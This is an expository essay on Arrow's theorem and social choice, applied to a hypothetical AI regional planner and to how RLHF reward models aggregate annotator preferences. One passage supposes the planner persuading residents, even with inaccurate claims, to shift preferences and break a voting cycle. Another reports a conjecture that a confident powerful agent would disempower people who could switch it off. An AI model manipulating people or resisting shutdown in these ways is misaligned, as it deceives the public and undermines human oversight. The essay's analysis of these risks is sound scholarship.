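Kemp and Ng replied that neutrality only expressed the requirement that nothing should count except individual rankings, and that they weren't calling it reasonable. Parks had defended his own condition in a similar way. If this defense was right, Bergson and Samuelson would have to accept neutrality, because they had agreed to use only rankings. Another of Mayston's examples shows why that agreement didn't commit them to neutrality.

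| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | x | z | w | y |
| Paul | w | y | x | z |

Peter prefers x to y and z to w, and Paul has the opposite preference on each pair, so neutrality requires society to treat the two pairs alike. Both men prefer w to y and x to z. Suppose society ranks x and y as tied. It must then rank w above y and x above z, which puts w above z and violates neutrality, since neutrality requires w and z to tie as well.

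The rankings contain a reason for the difference. Peter ranks z and w between x and y, so he has less at stake in choosing between z and w than between x and y. For Paul it is the other way round. A planner that uses only rankings can still take this information into account, though it may have good reasons not to.

Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Parks mistakenly assumed the same formula *W* must rank the states identically however anyone's utility numbers are rescaled. Bergson and Samuelson had held that *W* changes with the numbers, as in the square-root example. If *W* can change, neither neutrality nor the existence of a dictator follows.

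### What the dispute was about

Fleurbaey and Mongin side with the welfare economists but reject much of their defense. They call the number of profiles a red herring. Bergson and Samuelson thought that any society could have a welfare function, whatever its members wanted, so they had an answer for every profile but refused to make the answer for one depend on the answer for another. Sen had made the same point in 1977, and by 1983 Arrow agreed that the existence of such functions was not a problem. The disagreement was about whether the rankings for different societies should be consistent with each other.

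The bread-and-wine function neither compares people's utilities nor is dictatorial, although the textbook lesson had been that a welfare function must do one or the other. It violates independence, because comparing two allocations requires knowing which other bundles Peter and Paul would like equally well. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that Arrow's independence condition combines two demands, that the planner use only ordinal information and that it judge each pair of options in isolation. They see no obvious reason to blame the impossibility on one more than the other.

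Samuelson has been criticized harshly for attacking neutrality for years while praising independence. He did not reject independence for welfare economics until 1987. His examples may have misled him. If chocolates are the only good and everybody wants more of them, only one preference profile is possible, so independence rules nothing out.

They also think the Bergson-Samuelson function was useless for making policy because its inventors never specified its shape. Samuelson had written that "any possible opinion is admissible". The unspecified shape seems to me the more serious problem for a planner. The one-profile objection leaves the region's planner free to choose any of 13 rankings and gives it no reason to prefer one.

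### Buchanan's objection

Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, attacked a different assumption, that society should have a consistent ranking. He argued that calling a group rational or irrational credits it with an "organic existence apart from that of its individual components", when only individuals have goals and make choices. A vote combines their choices under some rule, and the results need not form a consistent ranking. *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of his 1962 book with Gordon Tullock, adds that there is no reason to think such a ranking desirable either.

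Buchanan even saw some good in majority cycles. If another majority can always overturn today's decision, the decision stays provisional, the losers keep arguing, and the group may move closer to consensus. A majority that never faced this threat could dominate everybody else permanently.

Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, replies that Arrow never supposed that society had a mind. Arrow asked whether the list a procedure produces is an ordering, a question that applies to any list. Denis also thinks the defense of cycles confuses rankings made at different times. Today's ranking covers what society could bring about today. Society can make a new ranking tomorrow, with new information and new preferences, and an inconsistent ranking today does not help it do so.

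Suzumura (2002) argues that any collective body that designs and carries out economic policy, weighing its costs and benefits for members, can't avoid making judgments of social welfare. Buchanan's point is a strong objection to treating a legislature or a market as a single chooser, because nobody in particular selects the outcome. But a planner does select the outcome, so a cycle leaves it unable to pick a best option, whether or not society is an agent. If the planner values taking turns, it can add a rotation to its options and rank that too.

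The impossibility might remain even if the demand for consistency is dropped. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, agreed that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them to the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He then extended Arrow's theorem so that it required no internal consistency of social choice.

### A planner that runs for decades

An AI planner that governs the region for thirty years will face many preference profiles, because people will move in, die and change their minds. Its designers have to choose a procedure before they know what those people will want, which was Arrow's reason for considering many profiles. Even on the first day, the designers would need to know how the planner responds to slightly different preferences, because their data about the residents will contain mistakes.

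Arrow's framework holds the people and the options fixed, so it doesn't quite describe this planner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the theorem is still relevant, because if no procedure meets the conditions for one fixed group and one fixed list of options, presumably none meets them when both keep changing.

But a planner that meets many profiles doesn't have to accept independence. It could follow Little and produce a new ranking for each profile, with no required link between the rankings. Then one commuter's change of mind about the rail line could lead the planner to reverse its ranking of the hospital and the schools, and it wouldn't have to explain why. Residents could neither predict its decisions nor check them.

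Mayston proposed a weaker condition than independence, under which the ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two and whatever lies between them. Unlike independence, this condition allows the Borda count to move the hospital above the schools when the parents raise the rail line to first place. The rail line no longer lies between the schools and the hospital in the parents' ranking, which may be a sign that the parents care less about the difference between the two. If the parents had instead changed their minds about something they liked less than either project, the condition would have kept the hospital and the schools in the same order. The bread-and-wine function also satisfies the condition, so a planner can be consistent across changing preferences without having a dictator.

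Pearce (2021) goes further in *Individual and Social Welfare*, arguing that a rational and sympathetic observer who has only people's rankings should violate independence. Pearce treats a ranking as partial evidence of what each option would be like for the person, and thinks the observer should use all of that evidence.

A planner whose ranking changes often also faces a practical problem. Even if each year's ranking is consistent, the planner could start a hospital, abandon it for schools and then abandon those. To avoid this, it has to rank whole histories, comparing "finish the hospital" with "stop halfway and build schools" and counting the waste against the second.

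The choice of formula matters more. Designers may well fix a planner's objective in advance, as the researchers did for the simulated tax planner. A planner that applies one fixed *W* to whatever welfare numbers it receives lacks the freedom that Bergson and Samuelson relied on. As Fleurbaey and Mongin explain, a fixed *W* must treat two pairs of states alike whenever their numbers are the same. If the numbers are only ordinal, and the planner has to handle every possible profile and respect unanimity, then one person must be a dictator. Parks's dilemma therefore applies to this planner, although it did not apply to Bergson and Samuelson. The planner's designers must either supply numbers that mean the same thing for different people or have it work out something like Peter's 40 percent again whenever his preferences change.

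## Restricting preferences or accepting an incomplete ranking

A planner that has only people's rankings of the options can still avoid Arrow's result by giving up universal domain or ordering. If it gives up universal domain, its rule has to work only for populations whose preferences follow some pattern. If it gives up ordering, it accepts a social ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked, or one whose ties aren't transitive. Neither approach requires comparing one person's welfare with another's.

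### Single-peaked preferences and the median

The best-known restriction, which Duncan Black studied, is that preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be put in one left-to-right order such that, whenever y lies between x and z, nobody finds both x and z at least as good as y.

Suppose five residents vote on an income-tax rate, and their favorite rates are 10, 20, 25, 40 and 60 percent. In a vote between 25 percent and any lower rate, the residents at 25, 40 and 60 prefer 25. In a vote between 25 percent and any higher rate, the residents at 10, 20 and 25 prefer 25. So the median resident's favorite beats every other rate. Black proved that the same holds for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences.

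The result doesn't depend on how far the other favorites are from the middle. If the resident who wants 60 percent decides on 90 instead, 25 percent still wins. This makes exaggerating pointless, as Hervé Moulin showed in 1980, but it also means the winner need not be best for the five residents overall. If each resident loses one point of welfare for every percentage point between the actual rate and their favorite, 25 percent gives the smallest total loss. If losses grow with the square of the distance, the best rate is the average, 31 percent.

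The median isn't the only possible winner either. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) describes a family of rules, adapted from Moulin's work, that add phantom voters with fixed preferences, one fewer than the number of real people, and then take a majority vote. When preferences are single-peaked, all these rules meet Arrow's other conditions. If all four phantoms favor a rate of zero, the winner is the lowest of the five real favorites, 10 percent, and if they all favor 100 percent, it is the highest, 60 percent. Arrow's conditions don't determine the phantoms' preferences, so the planner's designer has to choose them.

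In 1966 Sen found a weaker condition, value restriction, that also rules out majority cycles. It requires that among any three options there is one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences qualify because nobody ranks the middle option last. But suppose the hospital is so divisive that everyone ranks it either first or last:

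| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirees | Hospital | Schools | Rail |
| Parents | Schools | Rail | Hospital |
| Commuters | Hospital | Rail | Schools |

These rankings are not single-peaked on any line, since each project comes last for some group. But they meet Sen's condition because no group ranks the hospital second, and the majorities are consistent, with the hospital first, the schools second and the rail line third. The region's original profile failed the condition because every project came first for one group, second for another and last for the third.

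### Policies that differ in more than one way

Tax rates fit on a line because they differ in only one respect. Suppose the region instead sets two budgets, one for health and one for schools, and raises taxes to cover both. Retirees want $20 million for health and $10 million for schools, parents want the reverse, and commuters want $10 million for each. On a chart of health spending against school spending, each group prefers plans closer to its ideal point. The table gives the distance from each group's ideal point to four plans.

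| Health and schools ($ million) | Retirees | Parents | Commuters | Who prefers it to the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 4.2 | |
| 16 and 16 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8.5 | Retirees and parents |
| 16 and 5 | 6.4 | 16.2 | 7.8 | Retirees and commuters |
| 5 and 5 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 7.1 | Parents and commuters |

Three majority votes take the region from a reasonable compromise to a plan that every group likes less. Each group has one ideal and likes plans less the farther they are from it, but the plans cannot be ordered along a single line that fits all three groups' preferences.

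In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended his 1976 result and proved that when options vary in several dimensions, a chain of majority votes generally connects almost any two of them. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore reach nearly any outcome, including ones that everyone likes less than some alternative. The theorem assumes little about preferences except that they are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally.

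Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a plan can rarely survive every majority challenge, because the people who want to move away from it must balance one another exactly. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended this condition to a population spread continuously over the policy space. For any range of directions in which some people want to move the policy, equally many must want to move it in the opposite directions. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, found that in problems with several dimensions, even very modest differences in taste violate the known conditions for avoiding cycles. He thought these conditions were probably not much less demanding than complete unanimity.

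Feld, Grofman and Miller, however, show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a group toward the center than away from it, and they expect plausible agendas to end somewhere near the middle. In the example, getting from $13 million each to $5 million each took three carefully chosen votes, but a single vote would bring the region back. This is somewhat reassuring for a legislature, but a planner looking for the best plan will still find that a majority prefers some alternative to each plan it considers, including the central ones.

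Most people want more of a good thing rather than less, and regularities like this in economic preferences exclude many of the profiles that universal domain admits. Even so, Le Breton and Weymark conclude from their survey that some version of Arrow's theorem typically holds for the preferences economists care about, unless the options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked. Replacing majority voting with a rule that uses these regularities would therefore usually not avoid the theorem.

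The usual method of proof goes back to Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite in 1979. It starts with small sets of options that people could still rank in any order. Suppose the region can have 8 parks and 2 clinics, 4 of each, or 2 parks and 8 clinics. Everyone wants more of both, but no plan has more of both than another, so a reasonable person could rank the three in any order. Arrow's proof therefore applies within this set and shows that one person is a dictator over it. Another set of three that shares two plans with the first must have the same dictator. A chain of overlapping sets then extends that person's power to every pair of plans on which people could disagree. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2005) note in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* that similar results cover privately consumed goods.

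A planner working from survey data could never be sure that its population's preferences fell within one of the exceptions to Arrow's theorem. *Social welfare functions on restricted economic domains* (1991) proves that any set of economic profiles on which Arrow's conditions are compatible must be "nowhere dense". Roughly, the set is so thin that an arbitrarily small change in somebody's preferences can lead out of it.

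One exception does seem useful, for a planner that chooses from a menu rather than ranking every option. *Social Choice with Analytic Preferences* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2000) considers people who prefer options nearer to an ideal point, as in the budget example. Arrow's conditions still conflict if the planner has to rank all the options, but the corresponding conditions on choice are compatible if every menu includes a solid region of the chart. From a person's preferences over even a small region, the planner can work out their ideal point, and therefore their preferences over everything else. Independence forbids the planner to use preferences about unavailable options, but here it can infer them from preferences about the available ones.

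### Deliberation

Discussion might lead people to place the options along the same line. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) distinguish agreement on what to choose from agreement on what the choice is about, which they call meta-agreement. People who discuss energy may never agree on one source, but they may all come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness. Coal, gas and wind then lie on a line, and each person can pick a point on it.

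They tested the idea with nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues. In each poll, a random sample of the public answered questions, received balanced briefing materials and met for a weekend. Participants talked in small groups with neutral moderators, questioned competing experts, and then answered the original questions again. Six polls dealt with electricity in Texas. The others covered Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and New Haven's airport and the sharing of property-tax revenue among its neighboring towns.

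For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants and recorded what share of them it fitted.

| Issues | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little public attention (7) | 48.6% | 62.7% | +14.1 |
| Moderate attention (3) | 30.8% | 42.4% | +11.6 |
| Much public attention (3) | 75.1% | 74.5% | −0.6 |
| All 13 | 50.6% | 60.7% | +10.1 |

The three rows for public attention aren't directly comparable because the number of options differs. With three options and no ties, some line always fits at least two thirds of the participants. With four options, the minimum is a third. The largest rise was on revenue sharing, from 51.5 to 80.3 percent, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. Participants who knew more at the end of the weekend also moved more, by an average of 14.7 points against 5.2 for the rest.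 Agreement about the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues, so participants weren't simply converging on the same answer.

The polls are good evidence that discussion can organize a disagreement without ending it. They are weaker evidence that discussion prevents cycles, because every issue already had an option that no other could defeat by majority vote before the weekend began. Even afterward, about two in five participants had rankings that didn't fit the common line. Those exceptions may matter less than their number suggests. In *Partial single peakedness*, Feld and Grofman examine the rankings that remain after opposite ones cancel out, and argue that consistent majorities are much more likely in practice than people had thought.

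Discussion also changed the majority winner on eight of the 13 issues. In one Texas poll, wind and solar power was the first choice of 103 out of 149 participants before the weekend, but afterward energy conservation led with 115 out of 224.

### A planner that changes people's minds

A planner could narrow the range of profiles it faces by ignoring some preferences, such as meddlesome ones about other people's private lives. It could also change people's preferences.

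In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models persuade people, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

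In the region, two thirds of residents prefer the rail line to the hospital. If the planner converted just over a quarter of those residents, a majority would prefer the hospital, which already beats the schools. That would end the cycle, and the planner could build the hospital with majority support. The planner would convert nearly half of them at the rate in the experiments. Rating one proposal in a paid study isn't the same as ranking local projects, so the real rate might be lower, but any rate above a quarter would be enough.

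When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but the planner needs the majority only until it has built the hospital.

Arrow's conditions don't prohibit any of this, because they take the profile as given. If the planner persuaded everyone, weak Pareto would require it to respect the unanimous preference it had created. The planner probably wouldn't need to be accurate to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but that accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. They add that companies building such models could gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

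The deliberative polls also changed preferences, but their organizers balanced the briefings and trained moderators not to steer people toward any option or toward consensus. A planner trying to end a cycle has a reason to steer people. Its designers could make it use the preferences people had before it spoke to them, but then it would also ignore what people learn, such as what the Texas participants learned about electricity. Telling learning apart from manipulation requires a standard that Arrow's framework doesn't contain.

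### Oligarchies and vetoes

The alternative is to accept every profile but allow the social ranking to be incomplete. The most cautious version ranks one option above another only when everyone strictly prefers it, and leaves all other pairs unranked. This Pareto ranking is transitive, has no dictator, and satisfies universal domain, weak Pareto and independence. However, a single dissenter leaves a pair unranked, even in a population of a million, and the rule ranks no pairs in the region's original profile.

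If the planner must compare every pair of options and meet Arrow's other conditions, some group forms an oligarchy, even when only strict preference, not ties, has to be transitive. Gibbard proved this in 1969 and published the proof in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014). When all members of the oligarchy strictly prefer one option to another, society does too, and any one of them can stop society from ranking an option above one that he or she strictly prefers. Gibbard called this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the rule that let a single member of the old Polish parliament block its decisions.

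The proof reuses the three-row profile from the proof of Arrow's theorem. In the smallest decisive group, one member, Ann, has the retirees' ranking (hospital, schools, rail), and the other members have the parents' ranking (schools, rail, hospital). Everybody outside the group has the commuters' ranking (rail, hospital, schools).

1. The whole group prefers the schools to the rail line, so society does too.
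2. Suppose society also strictly prefers the rail line to the hospital. It must then prefer the schools to the hospital, as only the other members do. By the spreading argument, they would be decisive without Ann, but the group was already the smallest possible.
3. So society doesn't rank the rail line above the hospital, although Ann is the only person who prefers the hospital. By independence, she can block that ranking whenever everyone else opposes her, and a similar spreading argument gives her a veto over every pair.

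In Arrow's proof, the schools would also rank above the hospital if the rail line and the hospital were tied. That step fails when ties aren't transitive, so the proof can't shrink the group any further, and each member keeps a veto.

An oligarchy of one person is a dictatorship. If the rule treats everyone alike, the oligarchy must be the whole population, and any resident can force a tie. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proved a matching result for social rankings that are fully transitive but may be incomplete. Some group again prevails when its members agree, and society leaves a pair unranked if two of them disagree about it. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* extends Arrow's result, under certain conditions, to cases where individuals' rankings may also be incomplete.

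A compromise between full transitivity and Gibbard's weaker requirement doesn't help. In a semiorder, one option is strictly better than another only if the difference exceeds some threshold, which would suit a planner whose measurements are imprecise. Blair and Pollak, in *Collective rationality and dictatorship*, show that if the social ranking has to be a semiorder, the dictator returns. (This takes at least four options.)

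A planner can find a best option on every finite menu if and only if its strict preferences never form a cycle. A supermajority rule can prevent cycles. Suppose the planner ranks one option above another only if more than a set share of people prefer it, and otherwise treats the two as tied. With *k* options, a share of (*k* − 1)/*k* is high enough. In a cycle of *k* steps, fewer than 1/*k* of the people would fail to support any given step, so at least one person would have to support every step, and that person's own ranking would be a cycle.

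For three projects, the planner needs the support of more than two thirds of people to rank one above another. The region's majorities just miss this threshold, so all three projects tie. For 100 possible budgets, the planner needs more than 99 percent. Once there are as many options as people, it needs unanimity, so everyone has a veto. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved a more general version in 1977. If a cycle-free rule satisfies independence, treats all options alike and never counts extra support against an option, then somebody has a veto whenever there are at least as many options as people. A planner that divides a public budget will usually have far more options than people.

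In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) attributes the impossibility mainly to independence and what he calls fixity, the requirement that one social ranking determine choices from every set of options. Relaxing transitivity does not remove either condition.

### An AI with a partial ordering

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proposed in 2018 that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have incomplete rankings on purpose. He thought Arrow's theorem might not apply to such systems, since they may be able to compare people's preferences. His concern was a family of impossibility theorems about populations of different sizes, many of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them produces a cycle among four worlds like these:

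- **World 1:** a thousand people, all with welfare 100.
- **World 2:** those thousand people at 101, plus an enormous number of others at 1.
- **World 3:** as many people as in world 2, all at 2.
- **World 4:** as many people as in world 3, all at 3.

World 2 seems at least as good as world 1, because the original people gain and the new ones have lives worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as world 2, because it removes a great inequality and most people gain. World 4 is better than world 3, because everyone is better off. Yet many people think world 1 is at least as good as world 4, where everyone's life is barely worth living.

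Eckersley suggests treating such a cycle as a sign of uncertainty and leaving some of the comparisons open. He then proves that the planner must leave at least two open. Suppose it accepts the first three judgments and tries to leave only worlds 1 and 4 unranked. By transitivity, those three judgments make world 4 better than world 1, so the planner has still ranked the pair, contrary to the fourth judgment.

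The same argument applies to majority voting in the region. A planner that accepts the majorities for the hospital over the schools and for the schools over the rail line has to rank the hospital above the rail line, which contradicts the third majority. To avoid contradicting any majority, it must leave at least two of the three pairs unranked. If it keeps only the majority for the hospital over the schools, it can rule out the schools, but it has no reason in the profile to keep that majority rather than one of the others.

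Eckersley also considers a planner that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. For a cycle with *m* steps, it must give at least one judgment in the cycle a probability of at least 1/*m* of being wrong. In the region, it could give each group's ranking a probability of one third, so each majority judgment would have a one-third chance of being wrong, which is the most even spread possible.

He hoped this kind of uncertainty would make powerful systems safer. He conjectured that a powerful agent that is certain of its open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that an uncertain one won't unless they threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof of either conjecture, and the exception in the second is large because people who can switch a system off threaten nearly every objective it might have.

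The greatest difficulty, as Eckersley acknowledges, is how to act when the options are unranked. The system could do nothing, ask people, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. Some of these are sensible in particular settings, as when a medical system refers a hard case to a doctor. But if the planner does nothing, the region gets no hospital, schools or rail line, which is also an outcome and possibly the worst one. If it asks the residents to vote, the cycle returns. More research may reveal what people want, but here the planner already knows their rankings. It could fill some gaps with comparisons on which several welfare rules agree, but it would need welfare numbers to do so.

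A planner that treats unranked options as equally good can end up with something worse than it started with. Suppose it can't rank the schools against either the hospital or a slightly smaller hospital, but it knows that the full-sized hospital is better than the smaller one. If it accepts any swap between unranked options, it may exchange the hospital for the schools and then the schools for the smaller hospital. To prevent this, it has to remember the options it has given up and refuse anything worse than one of them. It still needs some way to pick between the hospital and the schools, and whoever supplies that method decides which one the region gets.

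## Dropping independence, and how language models are trained on preferences

A planner that has only people's rankings and produces a complete ordering for every profile can still drop independence, as almost every familiar voting method for three or more options does. The comparison of the hospital with the schools can then depend on how people rank the rail line or any other project on the list, so whoever draws up the list gains some power over the result.

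### The Borda count

The best-known rule of this kind is the Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda defended in the 18th century. With *k* options, the points can run from *k* down to 1 instead of ending at 0 as in the region's example. This adds the same amount to every total, so the ranking doesn't change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the loss of independence with 15 people and four options.

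| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | y | x | z | w |
| Persons 2 to 7 | x | z | w | y |
| Persons 8 to 15 | z | x | y | w |

Six people rank x first and nine rank it second, so x gets 6 × 4 + 9 × 3 = 51 points. Option z gets 8 × 4 + 6 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 52 points and wins. If person 1 switches to the ranking x, y, w, z, then x gains a point and z loses one, so x wins by 52 to 51. Person 1 prefers x to z in both rankings, and nobody else's ranking has changed.

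Person 1 could also make the switch dishonestly. If the ranking in the table is sincere, z wins when person 1 reports it, but x, which person 1 prefers, wins when person 1 lies. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that somebody can gain by lying in some profile under any rule that accepts every profile, always picks a single winner, has at least three possible winners and has no dictator.

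### Maskin's condition

The gap between the points a person gives x and z is one more than the number of options the person ranks between them. Person 1 first ranked nothing between x and z, then ranked y and w there. The gap grew from one point to three, which turned z's one-point lead into a lead for x.

The economist Eric Maskin treats this gap as a sign of how strongly the person prefers x. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his weaker version of independence, which lets the social ranking of two options depend on how each person ranks them and on how many options that person puts between them. This is stricter than Mayston's condition, which also lets the ranking depend on which options those are. Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets Maskin's condition and Arrow's other conditions, treats all people and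 all options alike, and passes a few milder tests.

This measure of strength is unreliable because two options between x and z show that person 1 cares a lot about the difference only if the options on the list are reasonably spread out. If the region's list contained five nearly identical rail routes, anyone who ranked the rail line between the hospital and the schools would seem to have a very strong preference between the hospital and the schools.

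The Borda count does fairly well in real elections. Sana and colleagues took 1,070 Scottish local elections, removed one candidate at a time, and measured how much the order of the others changed. Arrow illustrated independence with a similar case, in which a candidate dies. Of the five rules they tried, including plurality voting and the system Scotland actually uses, the Borda count changed the order least and agreed best with majority preferences. But a local ballot lists only a few candidates, and no one can suddenly add dozens more.

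### Fair social orderings

The bread-and-wine function from Fleurbaey and Mongin instead uses a person's whole indifference curve, meaning all the bundles of goods that the person finds just as good as the one they have. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet built a general theory of such rankings, which they call fair social orderings. They replace independence with the requirement that the ranking of two allocations depend only on the indifference curves through the bundles people would get in them.

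A simpler approach would be to look at the bundles themselves. Suppose a planner considers it an improvement to move a bottle of wine from someone with more bread and more wine to someone with less of both, provided the giver still has more of both afterward. Peter thinks a loaf is worth three bottles, and Paul thinks a bottle is worth three loaves.

| State | Peter's loaves and bottles | Paul's loaves and bottles |
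|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 10 | 1 and 6 |
| 2 | 2 and 9 | 1 and 7 |
| 3 | 5 and 0 | 7 and 5 |
| 4 | 5 and 1 | 7 and 4 |

State 2 is better than state 1, because Peter, who has more of everything, gives Paul a bottle. Both men are indifferent between states 2 and 3. State 4 is better than state 3, because Paul, who now has more of everything, gives Peter a bottle. State 4 must therefore be better than state 1, yet both men are indifferent between them, so the planner can't keep this principle and also respect their preferences.

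Fleurbaey and Maniquet therefore limit the principle, for example to people who have the same preferences. Even this limited version, combined with respect for unanimity and their substitute for independence, gives absolute priority to the worse off of two such people. Any gain to the worse-off person outweighs any loss to the better-off person that still leaves them ahead.

For a planner that divides goods, this is a serious alternative to comparing welfare. But it requires data on people's indifference curves, which ballots don't collect. A planner choosing between a hospital, schools and a rail line would also first have to describe each project as a distribution of goods among the residents.

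### Training on preferences

Developers of language models gave up independence too, although they chose their method for statistical reasons. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps.

1. The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text, and has it write several responses to each of many prompts.
2. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
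3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each response a number *r* that predicts these choices. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response z is σ(*r*(y) − *r*(z)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)). Equal rewards predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that 73 percent prefer y.
4. The developer adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting from its original behavior. Ideally, each response ends up with its original probability multiplied by *e*^(β*r*) and rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. The number β sets how hard the training pushes.

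The third step treats disagreement among annotators as random error about a single correct answer. If the annotators really want different things, fitting the rewards combines their preferences into a social ordering. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof that the ordering is the one the Borda count produces.

Suppose the developer knows, for every pair of responses to a prompt, the share of people *P*(y ≻ z) who prefer y to z, and the reward model can give each response any number at all. Let *D*(z) be the share of z among the responses that the developer samples for comparison. Training picks the rewards that minimize

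−Σ *D*(y) *D*(z) *P*(y ≻ z) log σ(*r*(y) − *r*(z)),

where the sum runs over all pairs. At the minimum, a tiny change in *r*(y) makes no difference, so the derivative is zero. Working it out gives

Σ *D*(z) *P*(y ≻ z) = Σ *D*(z) σ(*r*(y) − *r*(z)),

where both sums now run over z. The left side is how often y actually wins against a randomly drawn response. The right side is how often the reward model predicts it will win, which rises with *r*(y). So a response that wins more often must have a higher reward.

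An option's win rate is its Borda score on a different scale. In the 15-person example, each option faces 45 comparisons, because each person compares it with three rivals. Option z wins 37 of its comparisons and x wins 36, which matches z's one-point lead in Borda score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. Three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so training favors red although three of the five put blue first. Blue would have won if green had not been among the responses. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, which predict that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 percent do. The gap between the rewards for red and blue raises the odds of red over blue by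 about a third if β is 1, and multiplies them by 21 if β is 10.

Red wins because nobody ranks it last. The Borda count tends to favor options that everyone finds acceptable over options that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason trained models can feel like a "safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training.

In the region's original profile, each project wins half its comparisons, so the rewards tie. Training then does not change the model's original probabilities, and the recommendation depends on the text the model learned from.

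### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Many developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, so every *P*(y ≻ z) becomes 1 or 0. If training includes a small penalty to keep the rewards finite, the same proof shows that the rewards rank each response by how many others it beats by majority vote, which is the Copeland rule. In the example of the five people and their colors, blue beats two rivals, red beats one and green beats none, so the model would learn to favor blue.

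*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compared reward-model training in general to picking Copeland winners, but the comparison holds only if the developer discards the minority's votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result that training respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair. However, that evaluator may disagree with most of the population.

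So a seemingly minor decision about cleaning the data changes the voting rule. The Copeland rule also violates independence, and it treats a 51 percent majority the same as a 99 percent majority.

### Whether Arrow's theorem limits this training

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) made an early attempt to apply Arrow's theorem to language models. Mishra took the annotators' rankings as the profile and concluded that no voting rule lets a developer train a model while treating every annotator equally. Mishra also derived a limit from Sen's theorem about individual rights.

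The conclusion about Arrow doesn't follow, because standard training doesn't satisfy independence. The Borda count treats all annotators alike and always produces an ordering. In Mishra's own illustration, groups of 30, 45 and 25 percent of annotators rank three responses in the orders 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2. The majorities form a cycle. But if first, second and third places earn 2, 1 and 0 points, then for every hundred annotators the Borda count gives response 2 120 points, response 3 95 points and response 1 85 points. The reward model would rank the responses in that order, without a dictator.

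A developer could hardly keep independence, which requires the ranking of two responses to depend only on direct comparisons between them. A language model constantly produces responses that no annotator has seen, and the reward model has to score these using what it learned from other responses. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, emphasize this difference from an election, where every voter can rank a fixed list of candidates. They also warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input can't work. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that a developer is really choosing between settings of a model's parameters, which are far harder to list than candidates.

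Two developers with the same feedback can end up with different models because they combine it differently, so Mishra wanted developers to publish their voting rules. That recommendation is sound, but the reason for it is that dropping independence allows so many rules.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, took this more useful lesson from the theorem. A rule that uses only rankings has to weaken independence if it is to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes, and developers should choose the replacement deliberately. Their example has 23 voters:

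| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

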